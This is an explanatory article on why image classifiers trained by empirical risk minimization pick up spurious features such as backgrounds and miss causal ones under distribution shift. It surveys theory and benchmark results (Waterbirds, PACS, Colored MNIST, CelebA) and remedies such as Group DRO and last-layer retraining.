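# Learning causally sufficient features and avoiding spurious correlations under distribution shift

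## What do "causally sufficient", "spurious" and "distribution shift" mean?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "giraffe" or "horse", to a picture. Engineers usually build one by supervised training, in which they give a neural network thousands of pictures with the correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the predicted labels mostly match. The network first computes a representation of the picture, which is a long vector of numbers, each called a dimension. A small classifier at the end of the network then computes the label from that vector.

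The standard way to adjust the weights is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write it as a search for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

θ_ERM = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The loss is a number that grows as the prediction for picture xᵢ gets further from its label yᵢ. A model can lower the loss by using any feature of the pictures that predicts the label, regardless of why the feature predicts it. This becomes a problem under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on.

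### The giraffe on the grass

Suppose nearly every giraffe in the training set stands on grass, and the other animals mostly do not. Grass then predicts "giraffe" about as well as the long neck does, and a network that relies on it will go wrong when someone photographs a giraffe on concrete. Lv, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Causality Inspired Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*, use the giraffe to motivate a causal description of how pictures and labels come about. It takes the form of a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some noise:

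X = f(S, U, V₁)

Y = h(S, V₂)

X is the picture and Y is its label. A domain, or environment, is a set of data produced under one set of conditions; photographs might be one domain and sketches another. S stands for the causal factors, the properties whose relation to the label stays the same across domains, such as the animal's shape. U stands for the non-causal factors, such as the background, and V₁ and V₂ are noise. S and U both affect the picture, but only S affects the label. The network receives only X. Lv and colleagues concede that nobody can simply split X into S and U, since both are unobserved and neither has a precise definition.

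An intervention, written do(U), changes U from outside and leaves the rest of the system as it was. In the linear models of *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012), an intervention replaces the manipulated variable's equation with a constant and keeps the other equations unchanged. For the giraffe, this means replacing the grass with a car park, which changes the picture but not the animal's shape or the correct label. By contrast, someone who only observes a different U, by selecting existing photographs without grass, will find few giraffes, because giraffes and grass tend to appear together in that collection.

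Lv and colleagues also assume that S and U are statistically independent, but in the training photographs the two are clearly dependent. If they were independent, and the noise were too, the background would be useless for predicting the label and the giraffe problem could not arise. The assumption makes more sense as a requirement on what a method should extract (shape with no trace of background), and it is one of three properties that Lv and colleagues require of causal factors.

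### Four things that go by the name of sufficiency

Lv and colleagues call a representation causally sufficient when it contains all the causal information about the label. For a giraffe, that means encoding the neck, head, legs and everything else that makes it a giraffe. The definition doesn't limit what else the representation may contain. The whole picture, used as the representation, includes every visible causal factor, but it also includes the grass. A representation that encodes only the length of the neck leaves out the grass, but it may contain too little to tell a giraffe from an ostrich. A method can therefore learn sufficient features without removing spurious ones, or remove spurious features without learning sufficient ones.

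Causal sufficiency differs from statistical sufficiency. A representation Z is statistically sufficient for the label when it keeps everything in X that helps to predict Y, that is, when P(Y | Z) = P(Y | X). Suppose that bushes hide most of the animal in some training photographs. The visible part of its shape leaves the label in doubt, and the grass reduces that doubt. A statistically sufficient representation therefore has to keep the grass, while a causally sufficient one only has to keep the visible part of the animal.

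Lv and colleagues blur this distinction slightly by describing causal sufficiency in two ways: as containing all the causal information, and as containing information that explains all the statistical dependencies. The two descriptions are equivalent as long as every statistical dependence between image and label runs through S, as it does in their model. They differ if, for instance, a hurried annotator labels blurry animals by their surroundings, because the background then provides information about the recorded label that the animal's shape does not.

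In causal discovery, the field that infers graphs of cause and effect from measurements, a set of measured variables is causally sufficient when it includes every common cause of any two variables in it. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) credits this usage, which does not concern what a network's representation contains, to Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, show what happens when an algorithm wrongly assumes sufficiency. If a hidden variable L influences both Y and Z, the algorithm finds Y and Z dependent and draws an edge between them, although neither affects the other. A table that records animals and backgrounds but omits where each photograph was taken has the same defect, since the location influences both.

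Judea Pearl's probability of sufficiency is a number between 0 and 1 that attaches to a particular cause and effect. Take the cases in which both the feature and the label are absent, introduce the feature by intervention, and ask how often the label would follow:

PS = P(Y would be 1 if the feature were 1 | feature = 0, Y = 0)

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding a feature would make a label correct when it wasn't before. Painting a giraffe into an empty landscape should make "giraffe" the right label almost every time, but adding grass under a horse should never make it the right label. Estimating this probability, or the related probability of necessity, takes assumptions as well as data, because nobody observes what would have happened if the feature had been different.

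### What can change between training and use

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes four basic ways the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y can change.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A model trained on younger patients meets older ones |
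| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | New treatment protocols alter the outcomes of similar patients |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | A disease is more common at one hospital, with the same symptoms |
| Anti-causal feature shift | P(X given Y) | P(Y) | A different scanner renders the same pathology differently |

Concept shift is the hardest shift to correct because the learned mapping from features to outcomes is out of date. According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), reweighting the training examples or aligning the domains can often help with the other shifts, because some part of the data-generating process stays the same.

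These names describe statistics without specifying their causes. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis prediction model that works at one hospital but fails at another. Because the input distributions differ, the investigators try reweighting, a standard correction, but it barely helps. The hospitals turn out to use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

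The giraffe calls for a finer description, since X lumps shape and grass together. The relation between shape and label can hold while the relation between grass and label collapses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate the two by describing each input as core features x_core plus attributes a, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

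The first factor represents the evidence from the shape, and the last is the frequency of the label. The middle factor compares how often the attribute occurs with this label to how often it occurs with these core features, whatever the label. Yang and colleagues call a correlation spurious when this factor is far above 1 in the training data and equal to 1 in the test data. The factor is also 1 wherever the core features alone determine the label, so an ideal predictor would use the background only for ambiguous pictures, though trained networks may not behave this way.

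Group proportions can change too. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, distinguishes two situations. In domain generalization, a model trains on several domains and is tested on one it has never seen, such as a new hospital. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in the training data, but in different proportions. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp, since a test domain may occur only very rarely in training. Standard training lost accuracy on all ten datasets, but this is less informative than it seems because the datasets were chosen partly for showing a substantial drop.

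### Waterbirds and PACS

Two datasets serve as the standard illustrations. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to study a known spurious feature. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, which makes four groups here:

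| Training images | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

Yang and colleagues list the largest and the smallest group, and the 95/5 split fixes the other two.

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water gets 95% of the training images right but only half of the test images, and it is wrong on every image of a waterbird on land. Average accuracy can hide such failures, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network at the time, with ERM and default settings, it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. Their average weights each group by its share of the training set, so the group with 56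 images counts for about 1%.

The images in each group are generated the same way for training and testing, and the main change is in the group proportions. This is enough to change the relation between background and label. About 85% of the training images with water show a waterbird, but in the test set, images with water are no more likely to show a waterbird than images with land. The same shift can therefore be described as a change in group proportions or as a change in the relation between feature and label.

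PACS tests how well a model handles a change of domain. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced the dataset in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* because they found the existing photo-only benchmarks too easy. It has 9,991 images of seven categories (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) and is named after its four domains: 1,670 photos, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches (*Fuse and Attend*, 2022). Researchers usually train a model on three domains and measure its accuracy on the fourth. For example, they might train on photos, paintings and cartoons and test on sketches (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

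PACS changes several features at once, so it does not isolate a spurious one. A sketched giraffe loses its colour, the texture of its coat and usually the grass around it. A low score on sketches shows that the network relied on something that did not carry over, but not which feature it was. Waterbirds does isolate the spurious feature, but it is artificial. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to constructed shifts, in which they include both datasets, may not transfer to the shifts that arise in real use.

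### When is a feature spurious?

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that arises by coincidence or because a third variable influences both of the others. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) starts from this meaning, but most machine learning researchers call correlations spurious for other reasons. Bell and Wang (2026) reviewed 287 papers for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found only 12 that took a causal approach. Of the 287, 126 called a correlation spurious because it does not generalize, 104 because it is irrelevant to the task, 80 because it does harm, and 53 because a human would not use it. Some papers gave several of these reasons.

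The choice between them often makes no difference. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detector that picked up a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray, in a slightly different position at each hospital. All the complaints apply to this one feature: it has nothing to do with lungs, it will mislead the detector at a new hospital, no physician would diagnose by it, and a wrong diagnosis can hurt someone.

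A correlation can be stable without being causal. The tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious, but it is stable and works well for prediction. A causal relation can also change, as when a hospital revises its treatment protocols. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) reserves the term "spurious" for correlations that are non-causal and also change in the test data. Under distribution shift, the change is what causes prediction errors. Here, a spurious feature is therefore one that predicts the label in the training data through a relation that can change, such as the grass behind the giraffes.

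Whether a feature is spurious depends on the range of domains in question, because no correlation survives every conceivable shift. Bell and Wang find that researchers rarely specify which shifts they have in mind. For example, an animal's shape identifies it in photographs, cartoons and sketches. In close-ups of animal hide, shape would be useless, and a classifier would have to rely on the coat's texture, which sketches mostly leave out.

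## Why does training on labels not select causally sufficient features?

Training on labels can fail in two ways, which have different causes. The network may rely on spurious features, such as the grass behind a giraffe, and it may miss some causal information, such as the shape of the giraffe's head.

### When the background predicts better than the animal

Suppose a classifier has only two cues for choosing between two equally common labels. The causal cue, perhaps a blurry outline, agrees with the label 75% of the time. The background cue agrees with it 90% of the time. Among examples with the same label, the two cues are independent. The strength of each cue as evidence is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that it is right:

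causal cue: ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

background cue: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20

The best predictor adds these numbers when the cues agree and subtracts them when they disagree. If they agree, the total is 3.30, which corresponds to 96% confidence. If they disagree, the background wins by 1.10, which corresponds to 75% confidence. The predictor therefore always gives the background's answer. Now suppose that in a new domain the background agrees with the label only 10% of the time:

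| Causal cue | Background cue | Share of training examples | Share after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.5% | 22.5% |

The predictor scores 90% in training and 10% after the shift, while the causal cue alone scores 75% in both.

More data from the same source would not help. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. In training, the average loss is 0.56 for the causal cue alone, 0.33 for the background alone and 0.28 for the two together. ERM minimizes the average training loss, so it correctly arrives at the two-cue predictor, but this objective doesn't include performance in the new domain.

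This predictor uses the causal cue, but the cue affects only its confidence, not the label it predicts. If the two cues are its representation, that representation is causally sufficient. Only the weights on the cues are wrong for the new domain, and retraining the last layer on suitable data would fix them.

Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, comes close to this example. The label is whether the digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so the digit's shape can predict at most 75% of them. The colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in another and 10% in the test domain. In *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020), a network trained in the ordinary way reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data, while a network given only grey digits scored 73.0% on the test. The 91.1% is slightly higher than any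 rule based on shape and colour could reach, so the first network must also have memorized some of the wrong labels.

### When the causal feature predicts perfectly

Trained networks often rely on the background even when the animal's shape settles the label by itself.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied why training fails to select causal features, using tasks made as easy as possible. The causal feature predicts the label perfectly and has the same distribution in every domain. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, is independent of the causal feature given the label, and reaches the classifier as a separate input. Each condition rules out another possible reason for the failure.

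Their theorems cover linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. The sign of the total is the predicted label, +1 or −1. An example's margin is the total multiplied by the correct label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. When a linear classifier can fit all the training data, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss slowly approaches the max-margin classifier. Among the classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, this is the one whose weights have the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

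The simplest easy task has a causal input equal to the label and a background input of +1 or −1 that usually equals the label. Write w_c and w_b for their weights. The two kinds of example then require:

majority, where the background matches the label: w_c + w_b ≥ 1

minority, where it does not: w_c − w_b ≥ 1

The smallest weights that satisfy both are w_c = 1 and w_b = 0, so the max-margin classifier ignores the background, no matter how few minority examples there are. This toy version must therefore be missing something that real data has.

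The missing part of the explanation, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, is that the weights grow with the size of the dataset. When they fitted max-margin classifiers to features of MNIST digits and of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the norm of the weights increased with the number of training examples. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples, but they take the growth as given.

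This growth makes the background useful for keeping the weights small. A classifier that uses only causal features needs weights large enough to fit the whole dataset. Alternatively, a modest weight on the background can take care of the majority, which leaves the causal features to fit only the minority. Because the minority is small, the second solution has a smaller norm. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two norms a geometric skew. If r is the norm needed for the minority divided by the norm needed for everything, both using causal features only, the background weight satisfies

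1 − 2√r ≤ w_b ≤ 1/r − 1

With r = 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers a majority example's margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify the example if its margin was 1. As the minority grows, r approaches 1 and the upper bound approaches zero.

In the MNIST task, the max-margin classifier did worse on reversed backgrounds as the training correlation rose from none to perfect. The researchers also tested ResNets. When they added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images and the line's colour matched the class only in training, test accuracy fell by roughly 10% or more. In another test, they tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, with no correlation between tint and label. Accuracy on all-green photographs fell by about 20% or more. They attribute this drop to a correlation, invisible to the eye, between the label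 and the difference between two colour channels. The theorem doesn't cover ResNets, so these experiments support the geometric explanation only by analogy.

### Small weights and noise

A large background weight is not always harmful, because the weight on the causal feature may be larger. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make this criticism of Nagarajan and colleagues in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, and describe a linear task in which accuracy does fall below chance. Each example has 300 inputs. One equals the label, another is a spurious feature scaled up tenfold, and the other 298 are random noise. The spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples.

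After 50,000 passes through 1,000 training examples, a linear classifier classified all of them correctly, with a loss of around one billionth, but scored below 40% on the test set. It was right on about 90% of the test examples in which the spurious feature matched the label and about 30% of the rest. A single input was enough to predict the label perfectly, and the classifier fit the training data, so neither a lack of information nor a failure to fit the data explains the low test score.

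Puli and colleagues attribute this to training's bias toward small weights. Because the spurious feature is scaled up, it needs only a tenth of the causal feature's weight to have the same effect. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature misclassifies the minority examples, but weights on the noise inputs can correct these errors. Each minority example has its own random pattern across the d noise inputs, and weights that match these patterns raise the minority margins in proportion to d, while the disturbance to the other examples grows only with √d. With enough noise inputs, a classifier that combines the spurious feature with memorized noise has smaller weights than one that relies mainly on the causal feature. The noise patterns don't recur in new data, so this classifier misclassifies new minority examples.

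The proof covers linear classifiers when the minority is small enough and the spurious feature is scaled up enough. It holds even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples.

If the preference for large minimum margins causes the problem, a different loss should help. Puli and colleagues prove that, in the same linear task with fewer inputs than examples, any classifier with exactly equal margins on all training examples uses only the causal feature. They therefore tried losses that increase again once a margin gets too large. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 70.8% with ordinary training to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the loss. On CelebA, where the task is to classify celebrities as blond or not and gender is the spurious feature, it rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%.

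These gains show that reliance on spurious features depends on the loss as well as the data, but they don't establish that deep networks follow the linear mechanism. Each average comes from only two training runs, and on CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points.

A penalty on large weights can also create reliance on the background in regression, where the label is a number. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus λ times the squared norm of the weights. In the paper's model, the label depends only on the core features (its name for the causal ones) plus noise. The paper measures reliance by replacing an example's core features with unrelated ones, keeping the background,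 and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero for a model that ignores the background.

Without the penalty, and with enough data to determine the weights, the covariance is zero on average. The penalty changes this. For example, suppose there are two features, a core feature with a true coefficient of 1 and a background feature with a true coefficient of 0. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. With unlimited data and a penalty of 0.5, the fitted weights are about 0.53 and 0.25. The penalty shrinks the weight on the core feature, and the background feature makes up part of the lost signal because the two usually move in the same direction.

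Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty λ with the lowest test loss on data like the training data lies in a range where the model's reliance on the background is positive and still increasing with λ. An engineer who tunes λ on ordinary held-out data will therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the background. The amount of reliance depends on how closely the background follows the core features and how much of the background's variation lies along a single direction. A feature with large variation needs little weight, like the scaled-up feature in Puli and colleagues' task.

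The proofs apply to linear regression and to random-features models, which are two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer. Experiments on a coloured version of MNIST and on CIFAR-10 agreed with the theory.

### What early training leaves behind

Gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier very slowly, and training stops long before reaching it. Nagarajan and colleagues show that this makes the trained classifier rely on the background even in the toy task with two inputs, where the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight. They call this cause a statistical skew because it depends on how many examples are in the majority, not on where the examples lie.

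At the start of training, all examples have about the same loss and affect the weights about equally. If the background matches the label in a fraction p of the examples, the first steps increase the weight on the background in proportion to p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This factor is 0.8 when p = 0.9 and zero when p = 0.5. Later steps could undo the increase, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls.

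The toy task is simple enough to follow to the end. With the exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy and is easier to analyse, the average loss is

e^(−w_c) × [p e^(−w_b) + (1 − p) e^(w_b)]

For any fixed w_c, this is lowest at w_b = ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), which is about 1.10 when p = 0.9, and the background weight converges to this value. The causal weight keeps growing, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the training time t, so the ratio of the background weight to the causal weight falls roughly as 1.10 / ln t. Halving this ratio requires squaring the training time, so it falls from about 0.16 after 1,000 units of time to about 0.08 after a million.

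The general theorem gives bounds of the same form for linear classifiers on any easy task without a geometric skew. In the toy task, the leftover background weight does little harm because the causal weight soon exceeds it. The classifier makes errors if the background feature is stronger in the test data and its correlation with the label is also reversed.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one in which a spurious feature matched the label and one in which it contradicted the label. They duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Duplicates don't change where the examples lie, so they add no geometric skew. Networks trained on the ten-to-one data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced data. This held for a fully connected network on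 MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 data had only 5,000 distinct images.

### Larger models and memorized examples

An overparameterized model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. Such models often have better average accuracy than smaller ones, but Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that their accuracy in the worst group can be lower. The researchers varied the size of the model and gave examples in small groups extra weight, so that every group counted equally in the loss.

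On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit the training data perfectly had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the models were simple classifiers trained on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations, and no model that fitted the training data perfectly got below 42.4%. All these models were trained with the extra weighting. With ordinary ERM, the worst group did badly at every model size, so shrinking the model is not enough by itself.

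A small model cannot memorize the minority examples, so when those examples count heavily in the loss, it can fit them only by using features that work for both groups. A large model can use a spurious feature, such as the background, for the majority and memorize the minority examples. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority, large models had almost no errors on the majority but a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. Large models did best when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size.

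The effect also depends on how noisy the causal features are. If they are noisy, a model that relies on them has to memorize some examples from every group, while a model that relies on a clean spurious feature has to memorize only the minority. Sagawa and colleagues prove for linear classifiers that the squared norm of the weights grows with the total number of examples when the model relies on the causal features, and with the number of minority examples when it relies on the spurious feature. When the minority is small enough, the max-margin classifier relies on the spurious feature and misclassifies at least two-thirds of the worst group.

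This also explains why the extra weighting stops working in large models. The max-margin classifier only has to satisfy the margin condition on each example, so changing the weights doesn't change it, but removing majority examples does. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than that of the best small network trained on all the data.

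Regularization seems to have opposite effects in two settings. In Bombari and Mondelli's regression, a stronger penalty on the weights increases reliance on the background, at least up to the strength that minimizes test loss. In Sagawa and colleagues' large classifiers, a stronger penalty lowered worst-group error. Those classifiers were trained with extra weight on the small groups, and the penalty makes those groups harder to memorize, which pushes the classifier towards features that work for all groups. In the plain regression, no group has extra weight, and the penalty shrinks the causal coefficients.

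### Features that don't predict the label at all

A network can also learn background features that are useless for predicting the label, even on the training data. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves this for two-layer networks trained by gradient descent, using ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. In this setting, the causal features predict the label perfectly, while the background features are independent of the label and do not overlap with the causal ones.

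When an example updates a unit, the unit's weight on background feature j changes roughly in proportion to the label (+1 or −1) times the feature's value. In a linear network, these changes cancel out on average because the feature has the same average value for both labels. But a ReLU unit learns only from examples that activate it. Once a unit responds mainly to giraffes, it learns mainly from giraffe pictures, and their average background is added to its weights. Horse pictures with the same background don't activate the unit, so they don't cancel the change. If the background later takes opposite values, it lowers the unit's input and can mask the causal features. Zhang and colleagues prove that linear networks do not have this problem.

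Such a background feature doesn't predict the label in training, so it isn't spurious in the sense used here. A method that removes only features correlated with the label would keep it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a better training target is enough to make a network robust. They trained new networks to reproduce the representations of pretrained networks, such as CLIP, that are robust to distribution shift. Each new network had the same architecture as the pretrained one it copied. The new networks did about as well as the pretrained ones on data like the training data. Under shift, they closed only about half of the average robustness gap between ordinary and pretrained networks on five datasets based on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and less on two other benchmarks.

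Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the gap, since any in the teacher's representation should affect both networks similarly. Their experiments on deep networks link the gap to feature contamination, but part of it could have a simpler explanation. A student can match its teacher on one set of images and still differ from it on very different ones.

### Causal information that training leaves out

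Besides learning features that training should have excluded, a model can fail to learn causal features that would have helped. One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple rules first and sometimes only those.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along a line, it needs four. Either feature alone can predict the label perfectly.

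Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with both a simple feature and complex ones, then shuffled one kind at a time across examples. Performance fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but the outputs barely changed when they shuffled all the complex features, even when there were 249 of them. The same networks learned the complex features without trouble once the researchers removed the simple one.

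The same result held for images. Each picture had a handwritten digit on top and a CIFAR-10 photograph below, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit, and shuffling the photographs had no effect on their outputs. One of those architectures could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. If the photograph were the causal part and the digit a watermark, the networks would not be using the causal information.

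The bias can even raise the error on data like the training data. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, and each complex feature predicted it perfectly. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on the test, although they reached 100% without it. In the two-cue example, using the background lowers the loss, but here the complex features would have given a lower loss and training did not find them. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

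Shah and colleagues' theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and a specific dataset with one simple feature, one three-band feature and noise. Their experiments use deeper networks, but the data are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, say that earlier work relied on such data because there was no general definition of a feature, and they establish the bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer. In an ordinary photograph, nobody can count the pieces of boundary needed to detect "giraffe shape". The claim that spurious features are usually the simple ones is therefore a plausible hypothesis, and Shah and colleagues present it as one.

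Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes the early stage of training and doesn't explain why the model doesn't learn the better features later. In their task, the causal and spurious features are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' definition, since each needs only a single cut.

Gradient starvation offers an explanation for why later learning stalls. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term for cases in which frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. The mechanism follows from the shape of the cross-entropy loss. For an example with margin m, the pull on the weights is proportional to

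1 / (1 + e^m)

At the start of training, m is around 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once one feature has raised the margin to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller, and the example contributes little to learning its other features. If grass has already made the network confident about most giraffes, it learns little about necks from those pictures. Features that the network has begun to learn may remain in dimensions that contribute little to the prediction. Adversarial masks address this problem.

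Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with points in two crescent-shaped classes. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. After a small shift made the classes separable by a straight line, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

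They prove that strengthening one feature lowers the network's final response to a weaker one. The theorem covers two interacting features, two classes and very wide networks that behave like linear functions of their weights, so it doesn't directly apply to networks whose features change a lot during training.

To counter starvation, the researchers replaced weight decay with spectral decoupling, a penalty on the squared size of the network's outputs that keeps the margins from growing so large that the gradients vanish. Test accuracy on Colored MNIST rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, although they tuned all the methods on the test domain. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, but part of that gain may come from tuning, because Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% with ordinary training tuned for worst-group accuracy.

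Limiting the margins should help under both explanations, so an experiment that only limits them, such as one with this penalty, can't show which is right. Puli and colleagues include the penalty among their margin-controlling losses. It also works in their linear task, where a condition of the starvation theory fails, and they attribute its success there to more equal margins.

In a further test on Colored MNIST, Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the colour, which pointed to the wrong label about nine times out of ten. The network trained ordinarily and the one trained with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use the colour. The ordinary network assigned almost complete confidence to its answers, and the spectral decoupling network assigned much less. This lower confidence in the colour let the second network use the digits' shape when they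 were present, and it scored 67.2%, against 23.9% for the ordinary one. Spectral decoupling had therefore strengthened the causal feature without removing the spurious one.

Shah and colleagues' shuffling tests likewise measure a network's final outputs. If shuffling the photographs leaves the outputs unchanged, the final classifier doesn't use them, but the representation may still contain information that distinguishes cars from trucks.

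## Are the causal features missing from the network, or present and outweighed?

If a network's representation contains the causal features but the last layer gives them too little weight, refitting that layer is enough. If the representation lacks them, a new last layer cannot help, and the rest of the network has to be trained differently. Low accuracy on images of waterbirds over land could have either cause, because accuracy depends on both the representation and the last layer.

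### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated the two with a method they call deep feature reweighting, or DFR. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, on the whole training set with ERM. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the others, and compute the 2,048-dimensional representation of each held-out validation image.
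3. Build a balanced set by keeping every validation image from the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. This gives about 500 images.
4. Fit a new last layer to the balanced set by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. Repeat with ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

In a balanced set, the background does not predict the label. In the earlier example with two cues, balancing would reduce the background's log-odds from 2.20 to 0 and leave the causal cue's at 1.10, so the refitted classifier would rely on the causal cue.

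The usual standard of comparison is group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, which trains the whole network to minimize the loss of the worst group:

min over θ of max over g of (average loss on group g)

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, give the equivalent form

min over θ of max over β of Σ β_g × (average loss on group g)

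where the weights β_g are at least zero and add up to 1. This is adversarial training in which the adversary controls only the group weights. If the four groups have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the adversary puts all the weight on the last one, and the network has to improve there until another group becomes the worst. ERM, by contrast, gives the waterbirds on land about 1% of the weight throughout. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but none at test time.

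The adversary can have almost no effect on a large network that fits every training example, since all the group losses are then close to zero. With default settings, Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO and ERM both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group of CelebA. Group DRO reached 86.7% with a much stronger penalty on the weights and 88.3% with early stopping, while ERM stayed below 40% both times. Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test, so they proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest.

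Kirichenko and colleagues compared the three methods:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Refitting one layer worked about as well as training the whole network to do well on the worst group. Both methods lost some average accuracy, because the background helps in the large groups that dominate the average.

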